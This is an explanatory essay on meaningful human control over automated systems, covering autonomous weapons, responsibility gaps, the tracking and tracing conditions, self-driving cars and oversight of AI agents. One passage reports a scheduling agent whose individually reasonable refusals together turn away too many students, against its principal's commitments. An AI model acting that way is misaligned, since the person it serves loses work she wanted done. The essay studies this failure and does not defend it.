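# Meaningful human control over AI systems, and whether it covers pressure on individual users

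## What is meaningful human control, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Meaningful human control is the kind of human control over an automated system that keeps some person morally responsible for what the system does. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars, medical robots and software that advises people or acts for them. The word "meaningful" matters because a person can be formally in charge of a machine but control very little. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gives an example that goes back to the philosopher Peter Asaro, in which someone sits in a room and has to press a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. A person fires every shot but knows nothing about the target or the consequences and makes no judgement about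 either.

A fighter pilot, by contrast, might launch a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and processors, and after launch a computer steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon and the wider situation, and judges whether this particular shot is lawful. Both people press a button because a machine has shown them something, but they differ in what they know and whether they are deciding anything.

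### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Roughly, an automated machine carries out a task by fixed rules, as a thermostat does. Engineers call a system autonomous, according to Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), when it can operate without direct human control in open, changing surroundings, guided by feedback from its sensors. (Article 36 is the British campaign group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control".)

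Governments have found it hard to define autonomous weapons. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) compares two official definitions. The British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent, which no existing weapon does, so that definition leaves nothing yet to regulate. The US Department of Defense included any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That covers Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to destroy, but also missile defences that few people object to, and arguably landmines. The paper treats meeting the American definition as necessary, but not sufficient, for the sort of autonomy that raises moral concern.

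Another set of terms describes the person's role. A human is "in the loop" if the system waits for her approval before each action, "on the loop" if it acts by itself while she watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" (or "off" it) if it acts without her approval or supervision. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with on-the-loop defensive systems, which can fire at incoming missiles or rockets by themselves because an attack may leave too little time for a human to respond. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and supervise it so that they can switch it off.

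These labels are a poor measure of control. The supervisor of a missile defence, who is only on the loop, plausibly controls more than the person with the light bulb, who is in it. Nathan Wood, in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), argues that even an off-the-loop system can be under meaningful human control if it extends its user's will instead of making decisions in the user's place.

### The responsibility gap

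Meaningful human control matters because of moral responsibility. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if others can fairly ask them to explain it and fairly blame or praise them for it. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn can produce outcomes for which nobody is morally responsible.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had suitable control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives in the light of them.
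2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for what happens while it works as specified. The manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, in response to surroundings that its manufacturer never saw. The manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do in a given situation.
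4. Often the operator cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast, or has more information than she does, or serves a place where no expert is available.
5. For some of the machine's actions, then, nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

Matthias's cases are mostly undramatic. In one, an adaptive elevator in an office tower learns the building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer built the elevator correctly, but a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the delay is not a defect in the usual sense.

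The argument is easiest to resist at steps 3 and 4. A manufacturer that cannot foresee a particular error can still foresee that there will be errors. Matthias grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but he distinguishes this from responsibility for the error itself. He also notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, so victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame. Some philosophers reject step 5 altogether and think that too many people are responsible in these cases, not too few.

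Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and drew a harsher conclusion than Matthias. Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic and that morality and law would have to adapt. Sparrow concluded that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons unless someone can answer for their decisions. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of surrendering soldiers deliberately rather than through a targeting error. In his example, the machine has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but none that could justify it. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

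The possible defendants are the programmers, the machine and the commanding officer who sent it out. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the system's limits, and a system that learns can come to make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Blaming the machine makes little sense if it cannot suffer, since nothing done to it would then count as punishment. Sparrow concedes that the officer can fairly be blamed if "autonomous" means only that the weapon is somewhat unpredictable. Long-range artillery shells also go astray, and an officer accepts that risk in ordering fire. Blaming the officer becomes unfair only if the machine really chooses its own targets.

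Sparrow needs a stronger premise than Matthias does. Matthias needs only a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict or control, while Sparrow needs one that makes its own decisions, and he admits that the sense in which it "could" choose differently remains "somewhat mysterious". A reader who doubts that machines choose anything can reject Sparrow's argument here. His best support is a comparison with child soldiers. Children make decisions, and the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, yet the children are not fit subjects for punishment. An agent can therefore be independent enough to weaken its commander's responsibility without being responsible itself.

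Sparrow holds that in a just war, we owe it even to our enemies that someone can be held responsible for killing them. Using a weapon wrongs the people it kills if nobody can be held responsible for their deaths, and an army that simply names an officer to take the blame risks wronging that officer.

Sparrow thinks that requiring a human to approve every shot would help for a time. But battles are getting faster, an enemy can jam the link between operator and weapon, and an army that drops human approval gains an advantage over one that keeps it. Human approval also does not always settle who is responsible. Sparrow describes a pilot whose computer turns raw radar data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but that decision depends on a classification that somebody or something else has made.

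### How the phrase entered the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the controlling system properly applied the laws of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, set these statements side by side. A human always sets some parameters of a mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a minimal sense, and a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing if this counts.

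The group therefore asked for a rule of international law requiring "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It listed three minimum requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings, the aim of the mission and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

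Meaningful human control did not require a person to direct the weapon at every moment. In its November 2013 briefing, Article 36 discussed a type of artillery shell that searches an area for heat signatures like those of a combat vehicle's engine and strikes the first match. The commander chooses the area shortly before firing but does not choose what the shell hits within it, which might be a tractor or a school bus. If the area is small and the time short, the commander can still be expected to know what else is there, and so can weigh the risk to civilians. The commander knows less about what else is there as the area and the time increase.

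The phrase caught on quickly with governments. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it helped that anyone could understand it, that it was vague enough for opposed sides to share, and that it let diplomats stop arguing over the definition of autonomy and discuss how much control there ought to be. In 2014, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping "over individual attacks" from the phrase, which left it unclear whether they wanted control over weapons, certain functions of weapons, or each attack.

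Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates to UN talks in Geneva, tried to supply the detail. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a human who presses "fire" when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not supply the control that is missing. From there they draw up four elements:

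- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

These apply before, during and after the use of a weapon, from design and training through the attack to any later inquiry. Roff and Moyes insist that control during an attack must be exercised at the tactical level, where the laws of war require humans to judge each attack. A general who approves a campaign does not by doing so control the attacks within it, and a machine may not go on from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. They worry that autonomous weapons will broaden the notion of "an attack" until a single approval covers strikes over a whole region. Telling armies to obey the law would not prevent this,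 because the broader notion changes what the law requires of them. They concede that nobody has fixed exactly where one attack ends and another begins.

Horowitz and Scharre looked at how soldiers, pilots and naval commanders already use weapons and identified three things these uses have in common. Operators make informed, conscious decisions. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. And designers have tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared the operators, well enough for effective control.

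Horowitz and Scharre mainly argued against a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, which demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of quickly calling off an attack. They reply that no one who fired a catapult had such awareness, and no one has ever been able to call back a thrown rock. A definition that most past warfare fails to meet cannot identify what is new about autonomy. This seems right as far as it goes, but unlike a rock, a loitering weapon may search for a target for nine hours. According to Article 36 (2016), people may need the power to intervene when a system operates for longer, because the information behind the original decision goes out of date. On that reading, the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

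They differ more over what the phrase is for. CNAS (2015), the American think tank that published Horowitz and Scharre's primer, told the Geneva talks that its account described how control works today and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept. Article 36 wanted a new legal obligation. It cared less about the adjective than about states spelling out the control they required, and said that "appropriate", "effective" or "necessary" would have left them the same task.

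### What the word "meaningful" adds

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) objected in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that lists of requirements do not explain why they include these requirements and not others. They proposed a theory of meaningful human control based on two general conditions, tracking and tracing. They first set out what they took "meaningful" to express, and their points closely fit the cases above.

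Having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, for two reasons that both apply to the button-presser. A person may be able to affect part of a process while the morally important part happens elsewhere, or she may have too little information and too few options to make a difference that matters.

Causal influence is not enough either. Someone can intentionally contribute a great deal to an outcome without being able to respond properly to the situation. She may not understand what the system can do, or the situation may be more than a human mind can manage. This applies beyond the light-bulb case, to people with real power over a machine. For example, a driver can have a working steering wheel but be badly mistaken about when she will need to use it.

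An institution might try to close a responsibility gap by naming someone who will answer for whatever the machine does. This works for some purposes, since the law can make people pay for damage on fairly simple grounds of causal control. But criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and a conviction without them would be unfair and hard to secure in court. Sparrow's officer presents the same problem. Meaningful human control is supposed to close the gap instead by arranging systems and institutions so that the person who answers for an outcome really had control over it.

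None of these points is specific to weapons. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso et al., 2024) describes how the concept has spread to automated vehicles, care robots and decision-support software. *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm et al., 2025) applies it to personal AI assistants, which plan and carry out tasks for one user. The person who is supposed to control such an assistant is a private individual. She may have gradually come to rely on it because its design nudged her to, or she may use it only because her employer or the people around her expect it. Does she have meaningful control over the assistant if she can direct what it does but did not freely choose to depend on it?

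## What conditions must a system meet to be under meaningful human control?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who can understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. They adapted both conditions from a theory of moral responsibility that was not about machines.

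### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control a person must have over an action to be morally responsible for it. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses two cars to argue that she need not have been able to do something else, though many people would say she must. The first driver turns right and could have turned left. The second also turns right, but a hidden fault in the steering would have made the car veer right even if he had tried to turn left. He never tries, so the fault makes no difference to what happens.

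Fischer says that the driver of the faulty car still has guidance control, because he steers to the right on purpose rather than, say, in a seizure. He lacks only "regulative control", the power to steer somewhere else. He might still have been able to try to turn left, so Fischer uses a device from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to remove that option too. In this version, an onlooker would interfere with the driver's brain at the first inclination to turn left, but never has to. The driver still seems responsible for turning right.

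On Fischer and Ravizza's definition, a person has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from her own, moderately reason-responsive mechanism. By "mechanism" Fischer means roughly the way she came to act, such as ordinary deliberation. The test for reason-responsiveness is to hold that mechanism fixed and ask what she would have done if the reasons had been different.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain that responding to reasons involves both recognising them and acting on them. Suppose somebody buys a concert ticket for $50. If it had cost $5 million, she would presumably have seen the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it. But recognising a reason in one such case is not enough for responsibility. If she would have thought $5 million too much but not $6 million, it would be hard to hold her responsible for her purchases.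 The reasons she would recognise must form an understandable pattern, and some of them must be moral reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza require much less for acting on reasons than for recognising them. They require only one possible situation in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it, because they think a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any. Many critics doubt this claim, and Fischer says he could give it up if he had to.

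The mechanism must also be the person's own. A hypnotist might give someone a perfectly reason-responsive way of making decisions, but it would not be hers. Fischer and Ravizza think that a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may have moral reactions to her because of those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random, so she cannot blame it afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this ownership condition to rule out cases such as brainwashing and "strong nudging", which becomes important when the controller is a private user.

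### From minds to machines

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is compatibilist, meaning it allows people to be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes fully determine them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose such a theory largely because the alternatives seemed unhelpful. Free will sceptics think nobody is ever responsible for anything, so on their view no weapon design could preserve responsibility. Libertarians about free will think responsibility depends on a special human power to escape prior causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that, on this view, handing any decision to a machine would remove human responsibility for it.

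Older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume held that a person acts freely if her own desires cause the action and nobody coerces her. This condition is too easy to satisfy. People with serious mental disorders often act on their own desires, and a person who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on may do so willingly.

The case against libertarianism seems weak. A libertarian can say that the commander freely chose to launch the weapon and must answer for what followed. Fischer also reports the philosopher Carl Ginet's suggestion that someone who rejects determinism could accept the core of guidance control and add that determinism must be false. So the two conditions probably do not depend on who is right about free will, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no position on that question. Fischer wanted a neutral theory because he thought that moral responsibility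 should not "hang on a thread", as it would if people stopped being responsible once physicists found that the laws of nature hold with 100% rather than 99% probability.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory mainly concerns what happens inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by treating the automated system as part of the mechanism through which a person decides and acts. They draw on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 argument that the mind can extend beyond the brain. If a commander launches a weapon that then picks its own target, the way it picks is part of how she came to attack that target. Whether she had guidance control of the attack therefore depends both on her own state, such as whether she was sane and sober, and on whether the weapon would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. This argument requires only that people act through weapons,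 not that minds literally extend into them.

The system therefore includes the operators and the interface as well as the machine. For a self-driving car, it also includes the surrounding traffic and the legal and political arrangements for driving, as Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*.

### Tracking

The tracking condition replaces Fischer and Ravizza's reason-responsiveness. The term comes from Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to distinguish knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be true. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. Rain stops play while she is making coffee, and the BBC switches to last year's final between the same players, which Federer also won. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, turns off the television and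 concludes that he is this year's champion. Federer does win when play resumes. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she did not know that he had won.

Nozick's explanation is that her belief did not track the truth. For a person to know some proposition *p*, it must be true and she must believe it, and two further conditionals must hold. If B(*p*) stands for "she believes *p*", they are:

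- ¬*p* □→ ¬B(*p*): if *p* were false, she would not believe it.
- *p* □→ B(*p*): if *p* were true, she would believe it.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Philosophical Explanations* points out that these are subjunctive conditionals, about what would happen, and not the "if–then" of elementary logic. An elementary "if–then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Since Federer did win, "if Federer did not win, she does not believe that he won" would automatically be true. For the boxed arrow, we instead consider the most similar situations in which he lost. In those she would have seen the same old footage and still believed that he won, so the first conditional fails. The second rules out beliefs that she would have lost if things had been slightly different but *p* was still true.

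In the case of a weapon, *p* could be "there are children at the target", with the weapon's sensors and software in place of the viewer. The system should register children if there were any at the target, and none if there were not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system that works with probabilities can qualify, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

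Facts are only half of the requirement, since a drone might detect children perfectly and fire anyway. Its behaviour must also follow the moral reasons of the relevant people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write out the conditionals only for facts, but the same form works here. Let R mean that these people's moral reasons count decisively against an attack, and let H mean that the system holds its fire:

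- R □→ H: if their reasons counted decisively against the attack, it would hold its fire.
- ¬R □→ ¬H: if they did not, it would not.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which applies the theory to crisis management, calls the two halves "world-tracking" and "reason-tracking". It counts responding to people's changing instructions as part of reason-tracking. A system needs both halves. A weapon with poor sensors and a strict rule against firing near children has the right reasons built in but cannot apply them.

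Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to be "responsive to the *human* moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the final effect. The system does not need any moral understanding of its own. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this notion of control with classic engineering theories, which are about the causal link between a controller and a device. Tracking is about how closely the device's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons, so a device may track a person's reasons poorly even if that person can operate all its controls.

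#### The husky and the wolf

A system can give the right answers without tracking what it is supposed to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to have learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies very well. It was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow and the huskies did not.

Suppose we test two programs on photos of 100 wolves and 100 huskies. The first labels the animal a wolf whenever the photo contains snow. The second relies on the animal's appearance and is right nine times out of ten, whatever the background.

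| Invented test set (100 wolves, 100 huskies) | Snow program | Animal program |
|---|---|---|
| 95 wolves and 5 huskies in snow | 190 of 200 right (95%) | 180 of 200 right (90%) |
| 50 wolves and 50 huskies in snow | 100 of 200 right (50%) | 180 of 200 right (90%) |
| 5 wolves and 95 huskies in snow | 10 of 200 right (5%) | 180 of 200 right (90%) |

The snow program fails Nozick's first conditional because it would still label the animal in the snow "wolf" if it were not a wolf. Anyone who saw only the first row would choose this program, since the animal program makes more mistakes on the first test. But the animal program comes much closer to tracking the difference between the two animals. Whether 90% is close enough depends on what the program is for.

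Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's description differs slightly from the actual experiment. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photos chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They wanted to know whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world. After the students saw which parts of each image had influenced the predictions, only three still did, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

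In another experiment, the same researchers found a reversal like the one in the table. They trained a program to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on test posts from the same collection but only 57.3% on websites about the two subjects, because it had relied on clues such as posters' names. A second version, trained with many of these clues removed, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. A good test score alone is therefore poor evidence of tracking. A weapon might pass every trial by identifying people near a front line instead of combatants, and the flaw would go unnoticed until there was a civilian in that area.

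#### How responsive is responsive enough?

Todd and Tognazzini raise an objection to guidance control that also matters here. They imagine a man called Tony who slaps someone to amuse a friend. Tony can see that Jessica's pain is a reason not to slap her, and he can see the same about everyone except his actual victim, whose pain he inexplicably cannot see as a reason at all. Fischer and Ravizza do not require a person to recognise every reason, so Tony seems to have guidance control, but it seems unfair to blame him for this slap. If they reply that his pattern of recognition is too odd to count, they would also have to excuse him if he slapped Jessica. As one possible repair, Todd and Tognazzini consider requiring that a person be able to recognise the reason that actually applied.

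The tracking condition seems to include this correction already, because it concerns the reasons relevant in the circumstances. A car that brakes for everyone except people in wheelchairs would respond to reasons on nearly every trip, but it would fail to track them whenever a wheelchair user was in the road. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are less clear on this when they turn the condition into advice for designers, where they ask only for tracking "in a sufficient number of occasions".

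The requirements for meaningful human control depend on the setting. Some researchers think a robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. A self-driving car has to obey all the rules of the road but doesn't need to account for the laws of war. Designers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that cannot cope safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it drives only in lanes that cyclists cannot enter.

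### Tracing

Tracing takes the place of ownership, and we already use the basic idea when we blame a drunk driver for an accident. He may have been unable to respond to reasons at the time, but he chose to drink when he knew that he would be driving. We would not blame him if somebody had secretly drugged his tea.

Responsibility for an act can also trace back to another person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Frances Kamm's reading of a case in which a captain tells a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and warns him that all of them will be shot if he refuses. Kamm thinks the captain is responsible for the chosen prisoner's death because he created the threat.

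Automated systems usually involve several people and at least one machine. Modern airliners, for example, have systems that steer them away from other planes. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system, although he can override it. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that the pilot must check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but did not, and the system then prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility can be traced to the missed check. He cannot check everything himself, so he relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them failed in their duty, that person may be responsible instead. Designers ought to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

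This leads to the formal condition. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, at least one must meet both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of those effects and their own role.

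The requirement to understand the system can be very demanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. This includes whether the weapon can obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general who is ordered to consider all this may still be unable to. Kozlovski points out that the theory does not define "understand". It might mean knowing how the system usually behaves, or it might require expert knowledge of how it works inside. He says the vagueness is deliberate, so that people can adapt the condition to different settings.

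The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know exactly what it cannot do, but do not feel responsible for how armies use it because they assume that the commanders will handle that. The commanders accept this responsibility, but they have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. Together, the two groups have all the understanding that the condition requires, but nobody who knows the weapon's limits also expects to answer for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap, which can arise even if nobody meant any harm.

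This verdict is open to doubt because the condition requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" their responsibility, and the programmers could surely have worked out that people might blame them for a weapon whose faults they knew about. To conclude that there is a responsibility gap, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have to require that someone actually be aware of their responsibility, and they do use this stricter wording when they describe the case. But then a programmer could escape responsibility by never thinking about it, which seems wrong. Fischer faces a similar problem, since on his view a person owns a mechanism because of her beliefs about herself, and he admits that many philosophers dislike this part of his theory.

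The stricter wording makes more sense as a way to prevent accidents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing should ensure somebody is able and motivated to stop things from going wrong, as well as identify someone to blame afterwards. A programmer who does not feel responsible, for example, is less likely to warn anyone. Kozlovski makes a related point about the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. To meet the tracing condition, the safety driver, or whoever else was to be responsible, would have needed the right training and a car that made it technically possible to act on that responsibility.

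### Control from a distance, and control of wrongful acts

Neither condition requires a human to be present when the system acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with Peter Asaro and others, who think a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda (2016) had argued that commanders could control an autonomous weapon well enough by following NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets. Under those procedures, commanders would use the weapon only where they could expect it to behave as they intended, and they would be to blame if they sent it anywhere else.

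Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that control can work at a distance like this, but doubted that the existing procedures were enough, because a commander could follow them without really understanding the weapon. They also agreed with the critics that the robots of 2018 could not follow the reasoning that the laws of war require, and that a robot starting attacks by itself on a normal battlefield would not be under meaningful human control. They objected to the technology and institutions of the time, and left open that both might improve.

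Control from a distance has become a practical question for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on someone's behalf. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent deals with dozens of messages an hour. Having to approve each reply would leave little point in having the agent, but occasionally checking its overall record would be too coarse. They propose that she write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the instructions. This gives her control only if changing the instructions would change the agent's behaviour, so the proposal depends on the tracking condition.

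A system can also be under full control while it does something terrible. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that this attack meets both conditions. The weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and to the features of the battlefield that she wants it to respond to. She understands what it can do and is clearly culpable for a deliberate crime, so there is no responsibility gap.

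They conclude that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. This must mean that control is necessary for the system as a whole to be good, not for each of its actions to be good, since an uncontrolled weapon might hit only lawful targets by luck, much as the snow program got 190 photos right.

The unlawful attack also raises a problem for the tracking condition itself. The danger to civilians is surely a relevant moral reason, yet the weapon meets the condition without responding to it, because the commander also ignores it. This suggests that the relevant reasons are simply those of whoever is in charge. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a self-driving car to follow society's traffic laws even if the person in the car has her own ideas about them, and they accept that people may disagree about whose reasons are relevant in a given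 case.

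## Which reasons must the system respond to, and whose?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but they give no method for deciding which reasons and people are relevant. This matters whenever reasons conflict. For example, the passenger in a self-driving car may be late for work, while the law forbids the car to overtake the cyclist in front and the cyclist does not want a car close behind her.

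### Proximal and distal reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, start from John Michon's model in traffic psychology, which divides driving into strategic tasks (choosing a destination and route), tactical ones (overtaking, merging) and operational ones (steering, braking). On this model, a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to her at any of these levels. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard is too weak, because someone who merely names a destination would be in control even if she understood nothing that happened on the way. Software could also count as a controller, although only people can be morally responsible.

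They proposed a scale that orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. Proximal reasons are simpler and usually closer in time to the action, and distal reasons affect the action through them. When a car steers right, for example, the driver may want to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early and to do well at her job. All of these explain the turn, and each is more distal than the one before. Social norms and values, including traffic law, are at the distal end of the scale, so governments tend to have more distal reasons than drivers do. Only the order matters, not the actual delay. An operator on Earth who steers a Mars rover away from a crater is acting on a proximal reason, even if the rover turns 14 minutes later.

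A car can track proximal reasons well and distal ones badly. In 2016 a Tesla driver died when his car, on Autopilot, hit a lorry. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it responded to his proximal reasons. But it did not respond to his distal intention to arrive safely, because its sensors failed to recognise the lorry and it had no way of recognising that he was in no state to take over. A better system might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control, which seems right and is probably the most useful result of the scale.

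AI agents can fail in the same way. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that declines meetings for the head of a research group, with a good reason each time. Over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students, because students tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal is a mistake, but together the refusals go against her commitment to supervising students.

For cases where reasons conflict, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give two rules as an example of what a designer might use:

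1. Respond to a proximal reason unless a more distal one conflicts with it.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

They illustrate the rules with two invented drivers. Lucy is driving manually in fog and does not see a wrecked car in her lane, so her car swerves around it. John reaches the same spot on autopilot and would rather not stop to help. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest, because drivers have a duty to help the victims of an accident.

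The rules treat these cases alike, but the two interventions serve different people. Lucy's car corrects her mistake about the road, which serves her own aim of getting home safely. John has made no such mistake, and his car overrides what he wants for the sake of other people. If anyone controls his car at that moment, it is the legislature. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow for this because they think a company or a state can also have meaningful control. They add that a different policy could give users more freedom by putting some proximal reasons first, and that the choice of which reasons to track "remains a normative question".

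A more basic problem with the first rule is that a more distal plan is not necessarily more important. Suppose Lucy planned to be home by six but decides on the way to stop and watch the sunset. Under the rule, the car should drive on, because stopping conflicts with her more distal plan. That can't be right, because people are allowed to change their plans. One could reply that she no longer has the old plan, but then the car must distinguish a change of mind from a lapse, and the scale does not help with that.

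Traffic law does not always take priority either, at least according to people who work on automated cars. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts and sorted the reasons they gave into thirteen categories. Several experts treated traffic law as a moral baseline. Another thought a car should depart from the speed limit if keeping to it in surrounding traffic would be more dangerous, but also wanted cars to obey the rules at roundabouts where local drivers ignore them. The interviews also suggest that the same reason can fall at different points on the scale. Efficiency can be a strategic reason for choosing a route or a tactical reason for not hesitating at a junction.

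Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, report that a clear majority of experts would have the car overtake the cyclist when the opposite lane is empty, even though solid double lines forbid it. Under the first rule, the car would have to stay behind her for as long as the lines continued. A defender of the rule could reply that the law serves safety, which is a still more distal reason, and that overtaking here is safe. But someone would then have to judge what each law is for, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

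### Normative and motivating reasons

The items on the scale are mostly intentions, plans and goals. Veluwenkamp (2022) objects in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that these are not strictly reasons, and that designers need to know which of two kinds of reason the system should track. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, while a motivating reason is what the agent takes to count in favour of it. On a standard account, a motivating reason consists of a belief and a desire.

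In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. People can also get the facts right but misjudge what those facts count in favour of. Motivating and normative reasons both occur all along the scale. A driver may be wrong that this exit leads home or that an early night will help her career.

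Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind it do. These theories are meant to explain why some people are not in control of what they do, such as a drug addict with irresistible desires, or someone under hypnosis or another kind of manipulation. The addict responds to her motivating reasons. She wants a high, believes the drug will give her one, and takes it. But she cannot respond to the good reasons she has for stopping. If control meant acting on motivating reasons, she would be in control.

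This is convincing for the addict but less so for hypnosis, which Fischer and Ravizza address with their ownership condition instead. A person whose decisions track normative reasons may still lack control if someone else has shaped how she decides. This matters for users whom an assistant has influenced.

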